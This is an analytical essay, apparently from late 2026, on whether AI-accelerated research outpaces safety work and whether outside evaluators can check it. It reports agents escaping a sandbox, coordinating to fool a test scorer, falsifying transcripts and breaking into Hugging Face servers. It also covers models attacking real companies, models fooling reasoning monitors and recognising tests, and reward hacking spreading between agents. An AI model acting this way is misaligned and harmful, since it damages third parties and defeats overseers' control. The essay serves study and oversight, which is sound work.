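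That is a remarkable result for alignment work, even though the agents spent about ten times as many hours as two people work in a normal week. But their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Scoring may be the main difficulty on other alignment problems. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when the results can be scored, but nobody has a comparable way to score whether a model would behave well when it believed no one was watching.

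Pachocki made the related point that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If the same is true of AI's help with research, AI may speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. Anthropic's early success with automated jailbreak-finding fits this pattern.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that it could also do alignment research. Fortune reported in September that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up with the fast progress this could bring in other capabilities, and OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" that it will. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but thought progress on alignment might still not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

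One of OpenAI's main ways of checking its models is to monitor the reasoning they write out before they act, but Pachocki reported that the company's evaluations showed it could rely on this less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers do have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the kind of progress visible in OpenAI's loss record, also weakens this monitoring because it makes models smarter without any written reasoning.

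Alignment tests have a similar problem. In November, METR researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A safety team could therefore improve its tests every year and still learn less from them. The agents' work is also an example of AI helping with safety research, but METR did not measure how much time they saved.

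These examples support Amodei's view that some safety methods are falling behind, but they don't show that safety research as a whole is progressing more slowly than capabilities research. Some advances help both, and Pachocki gave two examples. Training models on human feedback made early AI assistants possible, and researchers could monitor written reasoning only once they had reasoning models.

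OpenAI's restrictions that summer show another way a slowdown can fail to give safety work more time. In August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, its researchers used 59.2% less computing power for Astra but more for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI took this as a sign that they had moved some training and experiments to models without the new restrictions. If a slowdown works the same way, it could delay a company's best model while most of its research continues as before.

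### What would show whether the gap is growing

To find out whether AI is causing the acceleration, companies would need to separate its contribution from the effects of more chips and better data. They could report every few months how much computing power they need to train a model to a fixed level of ability. For a similar reason, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, called on companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress. Companies could also randomly choose which research tasks may use AI, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. Running the same trial with safety researchers would show whether AI helps safety work as much as capabilities work.

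It would also help if companies published when they first noticed each kind of misalignment, when they fixed it, and how they knew it was fixed. If a typical fault takes a year to fix and a new frontier model appears every six months, two generations of models will have the fault. If models appear every three months instead, four generations will have it. By this measure, safety work is catching up with AI progress only if repair times fall faster than the time between models.

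Evaluators could measure how well hidden faults can be detected by planting some in each generation of models and asking a separate team to find them. If the team finds 80% of the faults in one generation and 50% in the next, the models are becoming harder to check. This comparison would be more informative than a falling rate of bad behaviour on tests that models may recognise.

The amount of work agents do also matters. OpenAI's agents did more than three times as much work per human workday in mid-August as they had before June. If failures per hour of agent work had halved in that time, and people had worked the same hours, total failures would still have risen by more than half. Companies would therefore need to publish both the failure rate and the total.

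Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but decided it was worth it. A record of safety failures would probably be less useful to competitors, since knowing how often a rival's model misbehaves doesn't help them build a better one. It could be more embarrassing, though, especially for a company about to sell shares.

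## What the Hugging Face incident shows about controlling AI agents

Amodei's second reason for slowing down was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He acknowledged that it was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he took it as a warning.

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it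 had misled them. The other account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), accompanied a longer technical report.

### An impossible test

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, but the authors estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another.

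About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models to test the limits of what they could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but the agents could all download software from the same internal service, and they found ways to use it to reach each other and the internet.

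This had been going on since May. On 12 May, an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents were using the service to get online, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

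### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had worked out that it could leave messages on the shared service by putting them in folder names, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one reasoned. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

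The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents spent the following days trying to fool it.

An agent with a large budget took over much of the organising and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to swap their target programs for easier ones. Others tried to learn how the scorer worked or to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified results, though the falsifications they noticed were all small tests.

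The agents began looking at Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tests, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. By that afternoon another agent could run commands on the servers.

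About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

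Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

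### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI found out because agents also broke into its own research infrastructure, in a separate intrusion between 13 and 19 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also took full control of a group of research machines.

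Security software flagged unusual activity that day, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after being broken into. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI could probably have caught this much earlier. It already had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the version of the system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

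McKerchar, a security expert at Sophos, described the incident in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* as more about containment than about the attacker. The August reports, published later, support his account of how the agents got out. To that extent, the incident is evidence that OpenAI had safeguards it did not use, and a company can turn on a monitor without slowing its research. The incident also shows containment getting harder, because the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. More capable agents will presumably find more of them.

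### Was it a "fanatically devoted collective"?

Amodei's phrase fits some of the agents' behaviour surprisingly well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. In one case an organiser told an agent to shut down its own target program only if it would accept "permadeath", and the agent went ahead.

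But the volunteers' cooperation wasn't quite fanaticism, because they often thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Organisers deliberately recruited agents that had almost used up their budgets. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated when others urged it to end its run for the group's benefit, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

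The collective was also fairly disorderly. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. A few refused to take part in the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. But most agents with ethical doubts went ahead despite them. As one put it, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

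The rival reading, closer to OpenAI's, is that the agents were pursuing a narrow test goal that people had set. It explains the agents' motives better, since nearly all of them wanted to learn about the scorer. It also explains why the main organiser lost interest in Hugging Face after the attack revealed no connection to the target programs. The agents thought Hugging Face might help them pass the test, although Amodei wrote that they attacked targets "unrelated to the task at hand".

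People had asked each agent to exploit one program through one flaw. The agents replaced that goal with getting a passing score by any method, which researchers call reward hacking. Some drifted further and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

On balance, the evidence suggests that most agents were pursuing the narrow goal, and that they achieved as much as they did by acting as a collective. OpenAI's training probably contributed to both the goal and the collective behaviour. A training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages resulted from teaching agents to work together.

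The difference affects what developers should do. If the agents mostly wanted to pass, it would help a lot to let them report that a task is impossible and to reward them for stopping, as OpenAI now does in training. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because a new agent might join an existing group without facing an impossible task.

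The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One of the investigators gave a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people get.

### Was it one company's failure?

Amodei thought it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, and linked to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers hacking tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Each Claude model responded differently to the signs that it was online.

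- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but never stopped on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
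- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

At first Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe everything they found was part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint also seemed to be due to chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

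In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Like the OpenAI agents, it was a persistent model facing a task it could not properly finish. But in all of Anthropic's incidents, the model worked alone and did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

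Google DeepMind has seen cheating spread through a group of agents working on mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that learned to redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. A shared library stored every accepted proof, so other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems this way.

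Amodei was right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Models from at least two companies have broken into real systems during tests, and agents at a third company have spread a cheat among themselves. OpenAI is the only company where both are known to have happened together on a large scale.

Anthropic's follow-up gives mixed evidence on whether safeguards are keeping up. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still alarming. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

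### Could a swarm take over the internet in 6–12 months?

Amodei warned that between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one at OpenAI "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The only basis he gave was the accelerating rate of AI development. He did not say which abilities the July agents lacked, how quickly agents were gaining them, or how he had estimated the damage. Calling it "my worry" is fair, but it leaves readers to work out what would need to happen for it to come true.

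First, agents would need to break into a very wide range of systems. The July agents had already built something like a tiny botnet, in which 41 hijacked Hugging Face servers checked a public page every five seconds for new commands. Comparing those servers with the billions of devices on the internet probably overstates the difficulty, because a single flaw in popular software can expose millions of machines. The number of different flaws the agents can find, and how quickly defenders can fix them, matter more.

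The botnet would also have to persist. The July attack faded when the agents' runs ended, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. A more capable swarm could leave ordinary malicious software behind, but to keep adapting to defenders it would need agents running somewhere the developer could not shut them down. That might require copying the model, and the investigators did not report that the July agents had done this.

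Amodei assumed that the swarm would be about as misaligned as the one in July, whose agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Such a swarm would need some reason to seize the whole internet. The reason could be practical, since 66 of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues analysed were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials in general. An agent might keep acquiring computers if more of them seemed likely to help with an impossible task. But OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their training since July, so a future swarm may be more or less misaligned.

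Finally, the developer's safeguards would have to fail. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations that involve tools. If staff cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that agents will have the necessary skills by September 2027. If they do, there is a 20% chance that a large group of them tries something like this, and if that happens, a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. The overall probability is 1.2%. With damage of $300 billion, the expected loss is $3.6 billion, which would justify a lot of spending on monitoring. Safeguards are probably also more likely to fail against more skilled agents, so an estimate based on how well they work today would be too low.

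People might also build such a botnet on purpose. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to have similar capabilities soon. A criminal using an open model would not need it to be misaligned, and no developer would be monitoring its reasoning. Better alignment at the leading companies would do little to prevent this.

The warning will be hard to judge even in September 2027, because Amodei predicted what a swarm *could* do. If nobody has taken over the internet by then, he may have been wrong about the agents' abilities, or the safeguards may have worked. Evaluators could get a better answer by giving a group of agents an isolated copy of a large and varied network, with realistic defenders, and measuring how much of it the agents could take over and how long they could keep control.

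### Does cheating spread?

The July agents may have influenced one another less than it seems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* pointed out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Perhaps the board mostly brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this by controlling what agents saw. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

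Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. So seeing a successful cheat can cause agents to cheat even if they weren't looking for a way to do it. But these agents were only rigging an answer to a programming problem, which is a much smaller step than breaking into another company's servers.

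Catching the cheats did not prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat also teaches agents a method that works. If so, a company should probably remove rejected work from places where other agents can read it, though he had not tested this.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had passed. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always persist.

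Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. At OpenAI, the agents that declined to join the attack do not seem to have slowed the others much.

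The comparison between 7% and 94% matters most for Amodei's argument because it shows a gap in current evaluations. A company that tested this model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. At least one released model could therefore already resist this kind of influence in this setting.

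OpenAI's models also differed from one another. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 86% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Differences this large would be unexpected if safety methods lagged behind capabilities everywhere. Vaid thought alignment training might partly explain them. If so, some companies could reduce cheating a lot by adopting existing methods, and part of the case for slowing down at those companies is that they haven't yet done so. But the ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

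Copying matters more in a large swarm. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 agents cheat without copying anyone, and that six other agents can see each cheater's work, as in Vaid's networks. Up to 600 more agents will then see a cheat. If 10% of those copy it, the number of cheaters rises from 100 to 160, and if 44% do, it rises to about 360, not counting any agents that copy the copiers. A company running a swarm therefore needs to know how readily its agents copy each other, as well as how often they cheat.

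### Teams that take too little responsibility

Agents can also become less safe in a group without copying bad behavior. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers that all used the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

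The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system or fix a danger they had noticed, because it lay outside their own part of the work. Whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the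 difference between teams and single agents.

In July, the OpenAI agents went far beyond their assigned tasks, whereas these teams kept to theirs so closely that nobody looked after the patients. An instruction to stay within the task would have helped in July but might have made the teams' problem worse.

The researchers found a fairly simple remedy, which was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. Together, these steps usually brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

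More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The study covered only Claude models, but it gives little support to the idea that the gap necessarily grows with capability. It does show that one agent's good behaviour is a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave, which is a problem if companies deploy teams faster than they test them.

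## Can outside evaluators confirm that a company is pacing itself?

Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals or the government. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

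How much evaluators can confirm depends on what the company has promised. They can check fairly easily that it waited two weeks before putting a new model to work. They would find it much harder to confirm that its AI is improving more slowly than before, or that its safety work was good enough to justify continuing.

### What an evaluator would have to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, explained why this is not enough. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and models can recognise tests. Apollo pointed out that testing a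 final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Such tests are even less useful for checking a company's pace, because a finished model doesn't show what else the company was training. Suppose a company promises to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. To check this, an evaluator would need several kinds of records:

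- **Training runs.** A dated list of every run would show whether the company had started on the next model early.
- **Computing power.** The company's total use would show whether that list was complete.
- **Internal models.** Usage logs would show whether researchers were already working with the new model.
- **Incidents.** Alerts and reports would show whether the company spent the 60 days on problems it knew about.

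An evaluator can check a company's use of computing power much as an auditor checks its accounts, by comparing the chip-hours available with those recorded. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its records account for 66 million. The other 6 million would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 25 days. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have trained a model that it left out of its records. The evaluator would also need to see contracts, in case the company was renting chips elsewhere.

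Records for a single model can be misleading. An evaluator who saw only the records for OpenAI's Astra model in August would have reported a sharp slowdown and missed the work that researchers had shifted to other models.

Incident logs would also have been useful at OpenAI, where an evaluator reading them could have challenged the on-call staff's advice not to stop the June run, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

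Employee-like access could cover all of these records, though many employees at a large company can't see them all. Anthropic seems to have chosen a fairly generous standard. METR's six-person team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

### What METR could measure at Anthropic

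METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

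They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

This uncertainty makes a slowdown hard to verify. Suppose Anthropic were moving at twice its old speed and promised to cut its pace by a quarter, to 1.5 times the old speed. With an estimate as uncertain as METR's, evaluators couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise or done nothing. A much larger cut would be easier to detect, but evaluators would still have to wait for enough new models to measure it.

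So evaluators would probably do better to check what a company does than how fast its models improve. With access to the right logs, they could check both measures in Amodei's November essay, the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones. METR finished its work a month before that essay came out, so its findings don't cover whether the company is following these measures. If Lifland's estimates are right, a company could follow both without slowing progress much.

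Confirming that a company has done adequate safety work is even harder. Evaluators can confirm that a company ran an alignment test, but it may be unclear whether the model is aligned or has just learned to pass. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argued that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI.

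Cotra therefore wanted evaluators to spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do. Evaluators have had some success at this. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in which evaluators attacked a company's system for monitoring its own agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI later in the year. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Finding these is valuable for safety, but a company can fix a faulty monitor without slowing down.

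### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed up its four evaluators in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, as well as the evaluators' assignments:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.
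- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

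All of this could make OpenAI's models safer. But none of the four is meant to measure how fast OpenAI's capabilities are improving or how much computing power it uses in total, so even perfect assessments could not confirm that OpenAI had slowed down. OpenAI also hadn't promised to slow by any particular amount, so there was little to confirm.

Limited access has already been a problem. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* on 4 December. As a result, Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

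### Do evaluators need penalties behind them?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them, and that the supervisors are effective because they are backed by heavy fines. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Without government enforcement, he argued, an industry captures its monitors, especially when a lot of money is at stake.

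METR has no powers over Anthropic comparable to those US regulators have over banks, which supports Karpf's point about power. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, regulators must examine banks on site every 12 to 18 months, whether or not the banks want them there. They can also order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, remove its executives, and impose fines of more than $1 million a day for the worst violations.

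But these powers work only if supervisors use them. In 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed. It found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed.

Bank supervisors also say much less in public than METR does. US regulators keep their examination reports and ratings confidential, so the public often learns of a problem only when regulators issue a formal order. The best reply to Karpf starts with METR's main power, which is to publish.

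Scripps News published an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the same day METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up. The headline was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down.

A bad report could also make it harder for Anthropic to hire. Amodei wrote in November that many people had joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that other companies often copied such practices after losing candidates over them. If he is right, Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason to care what METR publishes than a company that had never claimed to be careful.

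Voluntary evaluation can also help lawmakers prepare to regulate. Amodei's November outline would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, and lawmakers could write better rules if evaluators had already learned which records they need and how companies try to limit access. This is a good reason to start now, as long as companies don't use the voluntary version to argue that a law is unnecessary.

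Karpf would rather make companies pay for harm. In his newsletter, he argued that AI companies would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites and the government enforced this strictly. Nobody would have to measure their pace. This could work well for damage like the break-in at Hugging Face, but fines are a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company could pay.

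Karpf is right that invited evaluators can't restrain a company determined to race. But they can help a willing company prove that it kept a promise. Amodei's plan needs this too, because each company would want evidence that its competitors had slowed down.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who can end the arrangement?

Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators' salaries. METR is funded mostly by donors. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use a lot of free computing tokens from the companies it evaluates. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

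This weakens the comparison with Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid for consulting as well as auditing. Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but Accenture set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude.

Karpf also worried about a revolving door. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expected that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. US banking law partly addresses this problem by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking pay from a bank they examined. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators also include cooling-off periods.

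People can also move the other way, as Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Someone who has worked at a company knows where to look, but may end up assessing friends. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quoted this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

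Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true as long as no law requires the company to let evaluators in. Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths, so OpenAI could decline to renew them.

### What companies can keep out of the reports

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This is an improvement on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked that review. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

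METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. In its November report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR had fewer such problems earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

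The subject of the November study probably explains much of the difference. A company can often let evaluators describe a model's misbehaviour without helping its competitors, but the best evidence about its speed may reveal how it trains models. Pacing may therefore be one of the hardest things for evaluators to verify in public. They could partly avoid this problem by publishing only a simple answer, such as whether the company waited as long as it had promised. Readers would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and Cotra warned that without published evidence, companies could more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

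OpenAI and Apollo agreed to a similar compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was off for a week. If Apollo can't find a record and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

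Companies have good reasons to protect some information. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but evaluators with access to several frontier companies will be attractive targets.

### When evaluators and companies disagree

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been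 more informative than "less than two".

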